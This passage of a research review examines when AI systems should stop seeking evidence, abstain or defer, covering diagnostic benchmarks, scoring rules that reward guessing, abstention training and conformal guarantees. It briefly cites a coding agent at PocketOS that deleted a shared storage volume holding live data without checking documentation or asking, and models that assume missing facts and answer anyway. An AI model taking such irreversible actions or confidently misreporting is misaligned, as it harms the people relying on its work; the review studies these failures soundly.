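The 51-point gain was for Claude Opus 4.8, which on its own answered too early in 11% of cases and never answered in 60%. Much of this problem came from how the researchers had set up the conversation. In a trial of 200 cases, hiding all but the model's last two actions raised its accuracy from 37.5% to 46.5%. Changing the reply format and the software that handled the replies raised it to 75%, before the researchers added the library or the reviewer.

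### When more questions don't help

Forcing a model to continue had a very different result in another study from September 2026, where the extra questions mostly added wrong diagnoses. In *CLIMB*, Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 interview simulated patients, most of whom had more than one illness. They made it keep asking after it would normally have stopped, up to 20 questions, and checked its list of diagnoses after each reply. By the end it had found, on average, 1.3 illnesses in patients with two, 1.4 in patients with three and 1.9 in patients with four.

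The two experiments differ in how the evidence was chosen. Feng and colleagues' models received the next finding from a published report, which usually led towards the diagnosis. GPT-5.6 had to come up with its own questions and tended to keep asking about the illness suggested by the patient's opening complaint. In a related test, a simple decision tree got more information from each question than GPT-5.6 did.

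GPT-5.6 also had trouble using the evidence. Even when given a patient's full record at the start, it named exactly the right set of illnesses in only 11% of cases from one source and 21% from another, so stopping too soon is a small part of the problem for patients like these. A basic statistical model correctly identified 79% to 99% of the sets from the first source's records.

### Who decides that the evidence is enough?

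Measuring premature stopping requires someone to decide when the evidence became sufficient, and experts don't always agree. The two psychiatrists in Safe-Psych agreed on whether a note supported a diagnosis in 90% of cases, but they called most notes sufficient, so they would have agreed about 76% of the time by chance. When both thought a note was sufficient, they chose the same section as the earliest point at which there was enough evidence 94% of the time.

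They also made these judgements after reading the whole note. Someone who knows how a case ends can see which early clue mattered, and may decide that it was enough for a diagnosis. A psychiatrist who had read only up to that clue might have wanted more information. If so, some of the diagnoses that Presacan and colleagues counted as timely were correct by luck.

Feng and colleagues used three language models to mark the sufficient turn and kept only the cases on which all three chose the same one. After this and further checks, 1,810 of 7,472 questions remained, and they selected 1,050 of these for the final set. Five graduate researchers with medical backgrounds then reviewed 200 cases, and the majority accepted 94% of them. The marks seem accurate for the cases that were kept, but these have an unusually clear turning point. In many real illnesses, the diagnosis becomes gradually more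 likely without any single finding that confirms it.

Ruling out every alternative is also a stricter standard than doctors use. A doctor who suspects bacterial meningitis starts antibiotics before the laboratory confirms it, because waiting could kill the patient and the drugs do relatively little harm. Answering at that moment would be premature by Feng and colleagues' definition but correct by the ideal learner's standard. The doctor can also keep investigating during treatment, whereas an answer in the test ended the case.

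Researchers could reduce hindsight bias by showing separate groups of experts the evidence up to different points and asking each group whether it would act, test further or refer the patient. The groups' answers might still be hard to compare. *Defining and Measuring Diagnostic Uncertainty in Medicine* (Bhise, Rajan and colleagues, 2017) describes the measurement of doctors' uncertainty as poorly understood.

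### What a fair comparison would need

The information in these tests is much tidier than what doctors get from real patients. A case report contains what its author thought worth including, usually after the diagnosis was known. Safe-Psych uses real hospital notes, but a clinician had already decided what to ask the patient and what to write down. Kesmen and colleagues built their patients by merging the findings of separate illnesses, and another language model answered questions as the patient. They cite earlier work in which a model's diagnostic accuracy depended on which model played the patient. None of the patients in these tests forgets a symptom, refuses a scan or gets better while the doctor waits.

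For doctors too, scores on written cases are an uncertain guide to how they behave on a ward. More than half of the studies that Aiyer and colleagues reviewed used written cases, and in one study nurses were less accurate and less confident in a realistic simulation than on paper.

In a fair comparison, doctors and models would get the same cases, including routine ones in which the first impression is usually right. Both would choose their own tests, and each test would take time, cost money or pose a risk to the patient. Both could start treatment provisionally or call in a specialist. When a doctor or model chose to stop, the researchers would sometimes require more tests, keep the first diagnosis in view, and check whether the answer improved enough to justify the extra testing.

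Meyer and colleagues' experiment comes closest to this, because it presented cases to doctors in stages and recorded their confidence at each stage. Models could work through the same four cases, but four is too few to estimate how often anyone stops early, and the 2013 material may have been in the models' training data.

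## Can models be trained to stop at the right point?

Training can improve a model's judgement of when to stop, but the gains usually shrink on cases unlike those it trained on. One reason is that a model can learn a shortcut that works in training but fails elsewhere, such as stopping once a conversation gets long. A more basic problem is that ordinary training rewards a model for answering even when it doesn't know enough.

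### Why ordinary training rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 30% chance of being right, guessing has an expected score of

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3

and "I don't know" scores zero. The model should therefore guess, and it should still guess if its chance is 1%. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show that under this kind of grading declining is never the best choice, whatever the model believes about the answer. They checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

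Developers use these scores to choose between versions of a model, so a change that reduces guessing can appear to make the model worse. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered 4,326 factual questions twice and declined to answer if its two answers disagreed. All four made fewer errors but also gave fewer right answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the change.

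Developers often use the same scoring when they improve a model's reasoning with reinforcement learning, giving a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The model's accuracy rose from 40% to 63%, but its stated confidence became no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.50).

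The model got 63% of these questions right, with a calibration error of 0.37. On six other sets, it got 54% right, with an error of 0.46. A model with the same accuracy would have these errors if it assigned 100% confidence to every answer, since the error would then equal the share of answers it got wrong.

### Penalising wrong answers

Suppose a wrong answer loses L points instead of scoring zero. Answering with a chance p of being right is then worth p − (1 − p)L on average, which is more than zero only if

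p > L ÷ (1 + L)

If a wrong answer loses 1 point, answering is worthwhile above 50% confidence. The threshold rises to 75% for a 3-point penalty and 90% for a 9-point penalty. The assistant choosing between two storage volumes had a 95% threshold because a wrong deletion lost 19 times as much as a right one saved, both measured against handing over the decision.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can guess freely in a quiz and hold back where mistakes matter. This corrects the incentive, but a model that is wrongly 95% sure of an answer will still give it.

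Training models with such scoring has had mixed results. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues tried four versions of reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B and found no consistent gain. Each run used only 504 questions, so longer training might have worked better.

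Terven and colleagues had more success with a separate selector, a copy of the model trained on 8,000 graded answers to predict whether a proposed answer was right. The system showed an answer only if the predicted chance that it was right was above the required threshold. For comparison, they asked the original model whether its answer was true and rescaled the result.

With the selector, the system answered 31% of trivia questions like those in training, up from 20%, and the share of its answers that were wrong fell from 23% to 14.5%. Lowering the threshold alone would normally have produced more answers and more errors, so the selector seems to have been better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

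On a second set of short factual questions, NQ-Open, the selector still beat the original model's own ratings but scored worse than a system that declined every question. The grading accepted only answers that matched a list, so it may have marked some right answers wrong. Even so, a deployed system might face larger changes than a switch between two sets of factual questions.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

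Instead of rewarding a model for declining, Damani and colleagues had it give both an answer and a confidence, q, and rewarded both:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate probabilities. A model with a 60% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.36 if it outputs a confidence of 60%, but only 0.20 if it outputs 100%.

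Under this reward, a model gains nothing by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence, which avoids any penalty but earns zero. If a model's chance of being right is p and it reports p accurately, its average reward is p − p(1 − p), or p², so it does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. With the logarithmic score, another common penalty, a deliberate mistake can score higher than an honest attempt, because an answer with an accurately reported 50% chance of being right would earn about −0.19 on average.

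The questions were a reasonable test of whether a model recognises sufficient evidence, because answering each one required two paragraphs and the researchers removed one or both from two-thirds of the examples. The new reward barely changed accuracy, which was 62%, but it reduced the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 and raised the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69.

On the six other sets of questions, the model still ranked its answers about as well as before (the AUROC stayed at 0.68), but its percentages were far off (the calibration error was 0.21).

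Discrimination carried over less well from mathematics, with AUROC falling from 0.67 in maths to 0.60 in other subjects. A separate classifier was trained to predict whether an ordinarily trained model had solved a maths problem. Its AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.55, close to chance, presumably because it had learned what hard maths problems look like.

Having a model write about its uncertainty accounts for only a small part of the improvement. When Damani and colleagues told the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its calibration error fell from 0.37 to 0.34. On unfamiliar topics, trained confidence may follow a model's consistency more than its accuracy, as Yax and colleagues found.

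### Learning which exchange made the difference

A confidence reward teaches a model to judge the answer it has, but doesn't teach it to decide whether to ask another question. In *CaRT*, Liu and colleagues trained a model to make only that decision. One model questions a simulated patient and another makes the diagnosis. After each reply, the trained model reads the conversation and decides whether to continue.

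To create the training examples, the researchers had GPT-4o simulate conversations between doctors and patients about 1,233 diagnostic problems. They had Llama 3.1 8B attempt the diagnosis after every exchange and measured how its success rate changed. They looked for a single exchange that raised that rate by at least 50 percentage points.

They then copied the conversation up to that point and replaced the decisive exchange with one that left the success rate below 30%. For example, a patient with a racing heart might say that the attacks come with a sudden fear of dying, which settles the diagnosis. In the copy, the last question might instead be about asthma in the family. The right decision is to stop after the original conversation and continue after the copy. GPT-4o wrote a reason for each decision, and the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a very small model, on the conversations, reasons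 and decisions.

Both conversations have the same number of exchanges and differ only in the last one, so the model can't use length to choose between them. Without such pairs, the model might learn to rely on length, because a long conversation is more likely to contain enough information than a short one.

Ordinary fine-tuning, which used the same number of randomly chosen examples, seems to have taught the model this shortcut. In three conversations that Liu and colleagues examined closely, the model became more ready to stop as the conversation grew longer, regardless of what the patient said. In a model trained on the pairs, readiness to stop rose sharply at the exchanges where diagnostic success jumped.

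Three conversations are too few to prove much, but the main results agree with them. The researchers compared each model with a rule that asked a fixed number of questions, set to match the model's average. On 100 new cases, choosing when to stop gave the untrained model and the ordinarily fine-tuned one almost no advantage over this rule. CaRT led to more correct diagnoses for the same number of questions.

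On 200 dermatology cases unlike those in training, CaRT still beat the fixed rule, but by a smaller margin. The other two models now did worse than the rule. This is some of the better evidence that training can teach a model to recognise when it has enough information, although part of the skill did not carry over to the new cases.

The evidence that the written reasons helped is weaker. They improved results in the main comparison but not in a more direct test, where models classified 102 conversations, some original and some altered copies. The untrained model was right 57% of the time, the model trained on pairs without reasons 85%, and the full version, which included reasons, only 66%. Liu and colleagues argue that the reasons improved the model's internal representation of the problem, because a simple classifier using the model's internal activity scored 77%, compared with 65% when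 the model was trained without reasons. That comparison used only about 30 test conversations, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The researchers also trained a model to judge when to stop reasoning about maths problems. It solved more problems on a 2025 competition exam while reasoning less. Changing one step rarely affected success in maths, so they made the "continue" examples by cutting the reasoning off earlier. This made them shorter than the "stop" examples, so length could again serve as a cue, which the medical pairs had prevented.

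The medical version also has limitations. "Enough" meant enough information for Llama 3.1 8B, and a better diagnostician might need fewer questions. The "continue" examples are also right only if the patient can still give a useful answer. If the patient doesn't know the crucial fact, a model trained this way might keep asking unless it had an outside limit like the one Zhang and colleagues imposed on their search agents.

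### Judging the question before solving it

Sometimes no further evidence is available and the model should say so. In one problem, Jenny gives a third of a pizza to Bill and a quarter to Mark, then eats two slices. The question is how many slices are left, which nobody can answer without knowing how many the pizza had.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, measured how often two open reasoning models noticed in their written reasoning that a question lacked necessary information, and how often they then declined to answer. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B noticed the gap in 45% of cases but declined in only 19%. Qwen3-30B noticed it in 53% and declined in 21%. When the models noticed the gap but answered anyway, they typically assumed a value for the missing fact.

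The Judge-Then-Solve method makes a model decide whether a question is answerable before trying to solve it. The model lists what the question provides, checks whether anything necessary is missing, and writes "answerable" or "unanswerable". If it writes "unanswerable", it must stop reasoning immediately and decline. The models first learned this format from 1,091 examples. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for following the format, acting in line with their verdict, and either declining unanswerable questions or answering the others correctly.

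The table compares this with simply telling the models to check for missing information and with reinforcement learning that rewarded the right outcome but required no verdict.

| Model | Method | Noticed missing information | Declined when information was missing | Answered solvable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 14B | Untrained | 45.3% | 18.6% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek 14B | Instruction only | 56.5% | 52.7% | 99.6% |
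| DeepSeek 14B | Ordinary reinforcement learning | 64.7% | 52.7% | 99.4% |
| DeepSeek 14B | Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 92.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | Untrained | 52.9% | 21.1% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | Instruction only | 72.8% | 65.8% | 98.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | Ordinary reinforcement learning | 69.4% | 63.6% | 99.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9% | 72.4% | 94.7% |

With Judge-Then-Solve, both models declined to answer in over 99% of the cases where they detected missing information. The format nearly guarantees this, because a model that writes "unanswerable" has to decline next. The format is still a useful fix for a failure of control, but it didn't always improve monitoring. Qwen detected missing information no more often than with a simple instruction to look for it, and it still missed more than a quarter of the gaps.

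After training, the models also declined some questions they could have solved. DeepSeek answered 92% of the solvable questions and got 87% of those right, so it solved about 80% of all the solvable questions, down from 92% before training. Qwen's share fell from 97.5% to about 88%. Gu and colleagues describe the trade-off as mild, but their correctness rates appear to leave out the questions the models declined.

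In this training, a model loses a point for declining a solvable question but nothing for answering it wrongly, so a model that sees nothing missing from the question should guess, however unsure it is. The method therefore teaches models to decline when a question lacks information, but gives them no reason to decline when they lack the knowledge to answer it.

Gu and colleagues trained their models mainly on mathematics and also tested them on history, science and medicine. Their main results average scores on these subjects with scores on questions like those in training, so they don't show how much of the gain carried over to other subjects. A model could have learned only to recognise maths problems with a deleted fact, which would help little when a patient leaves out a symptom. They also trained each version only once, so some of the differences between methods may be due to chance.

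### Stopping to save reasoning

Oh and Lee (2026), in *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents*, trained a system called StreamStop to stop an agent's reasoning once further reasoning is unlikely to change its next action. They recorded agents' reasoning in a simulated online shop and a text-based science game. Every 16 tokens, they made the agent choose an action based on its reasoning so far, and checked whether it matched the action the agent chose after reasoning in full.

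A small language model reads the reasoning as it arrives, and a component trained on these records decides whether to stop. Stopping at check number t earns

reward = γᵗ × y

where y is 1 if the action matches the one after full reasoning and 0 otherwise. The number γ is slightly below 1, so waiting reduces the reward. If γ is 0.99 and the chance of a match is now 80%, ten more checks are worthwhile only if they raise that chance above about 88%.

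In the shop, an agent running Qwen3.8-27B completed 42.8% of its tasks with StreamStop at this setting and 43.0% with full reasoning, but StreamStop used 42% fewer reasoning tokens. When reasoning was stopped after a fixed number of tokens, the agent completed 39.0% with a similar amount of reasoning. In the science game, however, the same model completed 50.1% of tasks with one fixed limit and 49.2% with StreamStop, and the fixed limit used about 40% less reasoning. The difference in success could be due to chance, but StreamStop showed no advantage there to justify its extra reasoning.

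Oh and Lee tested whether their system had learned to rely on length. They trained a version that couldn't read the reasoning and saw only simple measures of progress, such as the number of tokens received. For the same amount of reasoning, its actions matched the action chosen after full reasoning 89.6% of the time on average, compared with 94.1% for the complete system. Reading the reasoning helped, but length and other simple cues were enough for most of the matches. For Qwen3.8 in the science game, the difference was less than one percentage point.

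Even a perfect score on this measure wouldn't show that the agent knew enough to act. If full reasoning would lead the agent to buy the wrong jacket, StreamStop earns its full reward by letting the agent choose that jacket sooner. The researchers reduced this problem by training only on successful episodes, but the Qwen agent with full reasoning still failed more than half of its shopping tasks in the final test.

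StreamStop also controls only how long the agent thinks about evidence it already has. In the PocketOS case, it might have detected that more reasoning wouldn't change the agent's decision to delete the volume, and let the agent act sooner, without reading Railway's documentation.

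## What can statistical methods guarantee?

Statistical methods can limit how often a system makes mistakes without relying on its stated confidence. But the limits usually apply to the average error rate over many cases, and they hold only under assumptions about future cases.

### Counting cases without an error

The simplest guarantee comes from testing a system and counting its errors. Suppose a developer wants to show that an assistant deletes the wrong storage volume less than once in 1,000 times. If its true error rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, its chance of getting through m independent cases without an error would be

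0.999ᵐ

A system that makes errors at a rate of 1 in 1,000 or higher has at most a 5% chance of completing 3,000 independent cases without one. An error-free run of that length therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the system's error rate is below 1 in 1,000. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence takes about 30,000 error-free cases.

A good system can easily fail such a test. If the assistant's true error rate is 1 in 2,000, half the limit, it has a 22% chance of completing 2,995 cases without an error. A test that allows one error is easier to pass but needs about 4,740 cases. If the developer keeps retesting until the assistant passes, the 95% confidence level no longer holds, for the same reason that repeatedly checking a clinical trial's results produces false findings.

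The result also holds only if later cases resemble the tested ones. Suppose 1% of later cases involve a new kind of shared volume, and the assistant gets a fifth of those wrong. These errors alone give it an error rate of 1 in 500, twice the limit. If the original 3,000 cases all come from one company with one storage layout, they are not independent and may provide less evidence than 3,000 independent cases would.

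### Handling fewer cases

Few systems are accurate enough to pass a test like this on every case. In selective prediction, a system handles only the cases where its confidence clears a threshold and passes on the rest. Coverage is the share of cases it handles, and selective risk is its error rate on them:

selective risk = chance of handling a case and getting it wrong ÷ chance of handling it

Raising the threshold usually lowers both. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) shows how to choose a threshold that keeps the risk below a target. The method needs a trained network, some measure of its confidence and a separate set of cases with known answers. At each threshold, it counts the errors among the cases above the threshold and calculates how high the true error rate could plausibly be. This is the 3,000-case calculation, extended to allow for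 errors. Trying more thresholds makes a lucky result more likely, so the method requires stronger evidence at each one.

Their network got about 6.5% of the pictures wrong on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They set a target error rate of 1%, to hold with 99.9% confidence. The network then answered 79% of a fresh set of pictures and got 0.9% of those wrong. The confidence measure didn't have to be calibrated, because the method uses it only to rank cases. If it ranks them badly, the network answers fewer of them, or the method can't reach the target.

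A fall in errors, including a chatbot's hallucination rate, means little unless the coverage is also given. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) points out that withholding answers at random lowers a model's hallucination rate without improving any of its decisions. The selective risk, which is the error rate among the answers given, would stay the same.

Even perfect selection has a price. If a system is wrong on a share μ of cases and the target is α, it must withhold at least

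(μ − α) ÷ (1 − α)

of its answers, and it achieves this minimum only if every answer it withholds is wrong. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, applied the formula to models that pick out names in text. A version of Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters had an average error of 24%, so meeting a 10% target meant withholding at least 15.6% of its outputs. The 3-billion version had an error of 42% and would have to withhold at least 35.6%. Across 716 combinations of model, task, confidence measure and target, the methods Kotte tested could guarantee the target in only 51 to 80, depending on the method.

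Kotte also reused thresholds on different datasets, choosing pairs where the model's average error on the new data was above the target. The error rate on accepted outputs exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases. A monitor that was given the right answer after each output correctly certified none of the 16. But someone has to supply those answers, and a company that could check every output would have less need for a guarantee.

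### Sets that contain the right answer

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers, large enough to include the right one at a chosen rate. Suppose a system suggests diagnoses, and its developer has 99 past patients whose illnesses are known. For each patient, the developer scores how badly the true diagnosis fitted the system's expectations. The developer then sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one at position

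k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where n is the number of past cases, α is the acceptable rate of misses and the brackets mean rounding up. For 99 patients and a 10% rate of misses, k is 90. A new patient's set includes every diagnosis that scores no higher than the 90th score on the list. The guarantee is

P(the set contains the true answer) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee requires the new patient to be exchangeable with the other 99, which means the 100 patients were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new patient's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it is among the lowest 90 at least 90% of the time. The guarantee holds even if the system is poor at diagnosis, although its sets of possible diagnoses will then be large.

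The 90% guarantee is an average over patients. If nine in ten have common illnesses, the sets could include the right diagnosis for all of them and for none of the patients with rare diseases, and nothing in the sets would show this. A developer can calibrate separately for groups chosen in advance, but each group needs its own past cases. Without further assumptions, no number of past cases can rule out such failures among patients unlike any in those cases.

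Coverage of this kind also differs from the error rate when a system acts, as *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Suppose the system acts only when its set contains a single diagnosis, which happens for 20 patients in 100, and 10 of those diagnoses are wrong. If the other 80 sets all contain the right diagnosis, the coverage is 90%, but half of the system's actions are mistakes. A limit on selective risk is therefore more useful for a system that acts alone. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) provides one for language models, using much the same approach as Geifman and El-Yaniv.

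### Stopping a model's reasoning

When a model identifies that a maths problem is missing a fact but answers anyway, its reasoning often contains phrases such as "impossible to determine". Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, used these phrases to decide when to interrupt a model's reasoning. Every 250 tokens, a program counts how many of 102 such phrases the model has written and divides the count by the number of tokens so far.

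To set the threshold, the researchers ran each model on solvable problems, recorded the highest density of phrases it reached on each problem, and applied the conformal formula to those figures. They proved that the chance of wrongly stopping on a new solvable problem is at most α, provided the problem is exchangeable with the earlier ones. This guarantee doesn't cover how many unsolvable problems the rule would catch, because that depends on what the model writes.

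The researchers tested 12 open models, setting the thresholds on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. On four other collections, the rule stopped the models on 49% to 75% of the unsolvable problems. When the researchers instead used only a prompt telling the models to answer if confident, or to criticise unreasonable problems, the models declined at most 16% of the unsolvable ones.

The table shows how often the rule wrongly stopped on solvable problems, and what happened when the same conformal method used other signals.

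| Signal | GSM-MC | UMWP | MiP | MMLU maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain phrases | 5.4% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| Length of reasoning | 4.5% | 0.6% | 20.7% | 12.9% |
| Confidence from token probabilities | 5.1% | 2.1% | 16.7% | 20.2% |
| Spread of possible answers | 4.8% | 1.3% | 19.4% | 2.6% |

The four signals were about equally safe on GSM-MC, which uses problems from GSM8K, but some of them stopped far too often on the less familiar problems. The same theorem covers all four, so a developer can't use it to predict which ones will stay safe when the problems change. Xie and colleagues also tried a rule based on the gaps between phrases, which has only an approximate justification. It made fewer false stops than the conformal rule on every collection. In these tests, choosing a signal that stayed reliable on new problems mattered more than having an exact proof.

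### Accurate or "I don't know"

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines KWIK learning, which allows almost no errors and makes no assumption about which cases will come next. For each case, the learner must either give an answer within a set margin of the truth or say "I don't know" and then see the outcome. A run fails if even one answer falls outside the margin, and the chance of a failed run must stay below a chosen limit. The number of "I don't know" replies must also stay below a fixed bound, since otherwise the learner could succeed by never answering.

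One example is a bar with one regular who starts fights and another who prevents them. The owner wants to predict whether tonight's group will fight, but doesn't know who these two people are. With ten regulars, there are 90 possible pairs. A learning algorithm makes a prediction only when every pair that fits past evenings would lead to the same outcome. Otherwise it answers "I don't know" and observes what happens, which rules out at least one pair. It therefore gives this answer at most 89 times, although the regulars can form 1,024 different groups.

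This bound holds even if someone picks the groups to make prediction as hard as possible. As with the ideal learner, accuracy depends on one of the hypotheses being true, so the learner could predict wrongly if the bar had two troublemakers.

Li and colleagues also show how a learner that guesses can stop exploring too early. An agent looking for the cheapest route tries one that costs 13 and estimates from what it has seen that another costs 14. The second route costs 12, but the agent never tries it. A KWIK learner would recognise that it couldn't work out the cost of one part of the untried route, and would try the route to find out.

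Avoiding every mistake can require a learner to say "I don't know" many times. In *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum consider a learner that sees one number at a time and must say whether it is the secret number. With about a million possible numbers, it may have to reply "I don't know" about a million times. If it is allowed one mistake, it can answer "no" until it is wrong and never needs to say "I don't know". More generally, with a million hypotheses, allowing one mistake lowers the upper bound on "I don't know" replies from 999,999 to about 1,400. That trade is worthwhile when a mistake does little harm, as in a quiz, but not when it could delete a company's database.

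### Has the robot seen enough?

Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked how a robot can tell that a person has shown it enough examples of a task. A robot learning to drive by watching someone doesn't know exactly what the person values, such as how much they mind leaving the road. It therefore considers many possible goals, weighted by how well each explains the demonstrations. For each goal, it calculates its regret:

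regret = (best possible score − robot's score) ÷ (best possible score − score from random actions)

A regret of 0 means the robot does as well as possible, and 1 means it does no better than acting at random. The robot has seen enough when

P(regret ≤ ε, given the demonstrations) ≥ 95%

where the person chooses the limit ε. The robot estimates this from a sample of possible goals, with an allowance for the sample being finite.

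This rule measures how much harm the robot's remaining uncertainty could do. If the robot should drive the same way under every plausible goal, it can stop learning without knowing which goal is right. Few of the other methods here come as close to judging whether a system has learned enough to act.

Trinh and colleagues tested the rule in four simulated tasks. In the two simpler ones, it was nearly always right about whether the robot had seen enough demonstrations. A rule that stopped once the robot's behaviour had settled was much less accurate. Several similar demonstrations in a row can leave the behaviour unchanged even if it is still wrong, and students who stop when progress stalls can also stop too early.

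In a study with 11 people, the robot declared itself ready after seeing demonstrations for about a quarter of the possible situations, compared with 45% to 69% under the other rules. People also rated its behaviour slightly higher, but that difference could be due to chance. An older bound, based on how often the demonstrator visits each situation, would have required about 180,000 demonstrations to limit regret to 0.3.

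The saving depends on the assumptions that people usually choose better actions over worse ones and that their goal is a weighted mix of features the robot already knows. Poor demonstrations did limited damage, as the rate of false declarations stayed below 5% until about a fifth of the demonstrations were suboptimal. A missing feature could be more serious. A robot with no measure of passenger comfort can't consider any goal that includes it, so it might become confident in its driving while giving passengers a rough ride. The tests didn't measure how often this would happen, because the robot and the demonstrator always shared the same features.

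### Asking a mentor to avoid catastrophe

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a learner that can't recover from its worst mistakes. At each step, the learner either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some chance of causing irreparable harm, and the learner never observes that chance. Small risks accumulate, so a 0.1% risk at each of 1,000 steps gives a 63% chance of catastrophe.

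Asking for help is provably not enough in general. If the learner asks the mentor on a shrinking share of steps as the task gets longer, in the worst case it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even when the mentor would always avoid one. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions and chooses the safe action in each one independently. Asking in one region reveals nothing about the others, so the learner has to guess in most of them.

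The learner can succeed if two further conditions hold. The mentor's way of acting must belong to a known family that a learner could master if mistakes were harmless. Advice for one situation must also be nearly as safe in a similar one:

|safety of the mentor's action here − safety here of the mentor's action in another case| ≤ L × distance between the cases

where L is a fixed number. The learner follows its best guess at what the mentor would do, but asks if the situation is too far from every case in which the mentor recommended that action. Learning keeps its mistakes rare, and asking about unfamiliar situations limits the danger of each mistake.

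Plaut and colleagues proved that, as the number of steps grows, the learner's extra risk compared with the mentor's approaches zero, as does the share of steps on which the learner asks for help. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to a learner that must also do its task well.

These are worst-case results for an idealised learner, and the improvement can be very slow. Suppose each situation takes ten numbers to describe. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the 2024 bounds would allow the learner to ask on 72% of a million steps while its extra risk fell by only about half. A real learner could do much better, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

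Measuring similarity may be the hard part in practice. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 and 3.1 millimetres wide, which probably carry similar risks of cancer. To a coding agent, deleting a test volume and deleting one that also holds live data may look equally similar. The agent at PocketOS would have needed a measure that treated those two cases as very different. The guarantee also depends on the mentor giving good advice. PocketOS's founder didn't know about the shared volume, so he might have missed the danger even if the agent had asked him.

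### When to call a stronger model

Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, applied the ideal learner's reasoning to a small language model that can pass a task to a larger one partway through its answer. As the small model writes, a program uses signals such as its token probabilities to estimate b, the chance that the finished answer will be right. If the only choices were to hand over now or finish the answer, the model should hand over when

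b < q − γ/L + (T − t)κ/L

Here q is the larger model's chance of success, γ is the expense of handing over to it, L is the loss from a wrong answer, κ is the expense of each further step, and T − t is the number of steps left. If q is 90% and γ is 15% of L, the threshold at the last step is 75%.

The formula does not account for the option of waiting for more signals. In Shaikh's simulation, it handed over 62% of tasks at the first token. The full solution, calculated backwards from the end, handed over 40% of tasks in total and got 96.0% right, compared with 93.4% for the simpler formula.

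Shaikh proved that the best policy hands over whenever b falls below a threshold, which can change from step to step. The proof assumes that the signals are independent of one another once we know whether the answer will be right, which isn't true of real text. Shaikh also proved that, under the simpler formula, errors in b increase the expected loss by at most L times their average size. The program therefore needs accurate estimates of b, which the proofs don't supply. When 30% of the simulated failures gave the same signals as successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the program handed over fewer tasks because these failures looked safe.

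The test on real models used two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on 257 programming tasks. The small model solved 62.3% by itself. Handing 37% of the tasks to the larger model raised this to 74.7%, and total tokens stayed about the same because the small model abandoned many answers early. That comparison counts a token from the larger model the same as one from the smaller. The test also used a single fixed threshold, so it didn't cover the full solution.

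The estimates were no better than chance at the start of an answer (AUROC 0.51) and improved to 0.76 by the end. Early handovers therefore relied on the weakest evidence, although they saved the most work. Both models failed on 43 of the tasks. The formula assumes that the larger model has the same chance of success on every task, so it would recommend handing over these 43 as readily as other tasks that looked equally doubtful.

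## When can an AI's own judgement decide whether it acts or defers?

An AI system can reasonably decide for itself whether to act if its mistakes would be easy to undo and someone has tested its judgement on similar cases. If a mistake would be severe or permanent, the evidence so far is too weak to justify letting the system decide alone. Models differ widely in how readily they pass a decision to a person (deferral, or escalation), and their stated confidence is often a poor guide to when they should.

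### How sure is sure enough?

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested eight models on records of human choices. The models predicted whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, which of two films someone would prefer, and whom people would save in a self-driving car accident. After each prediction, the model either acted on it or escalated to a person. None of the eight is among today's leading models.

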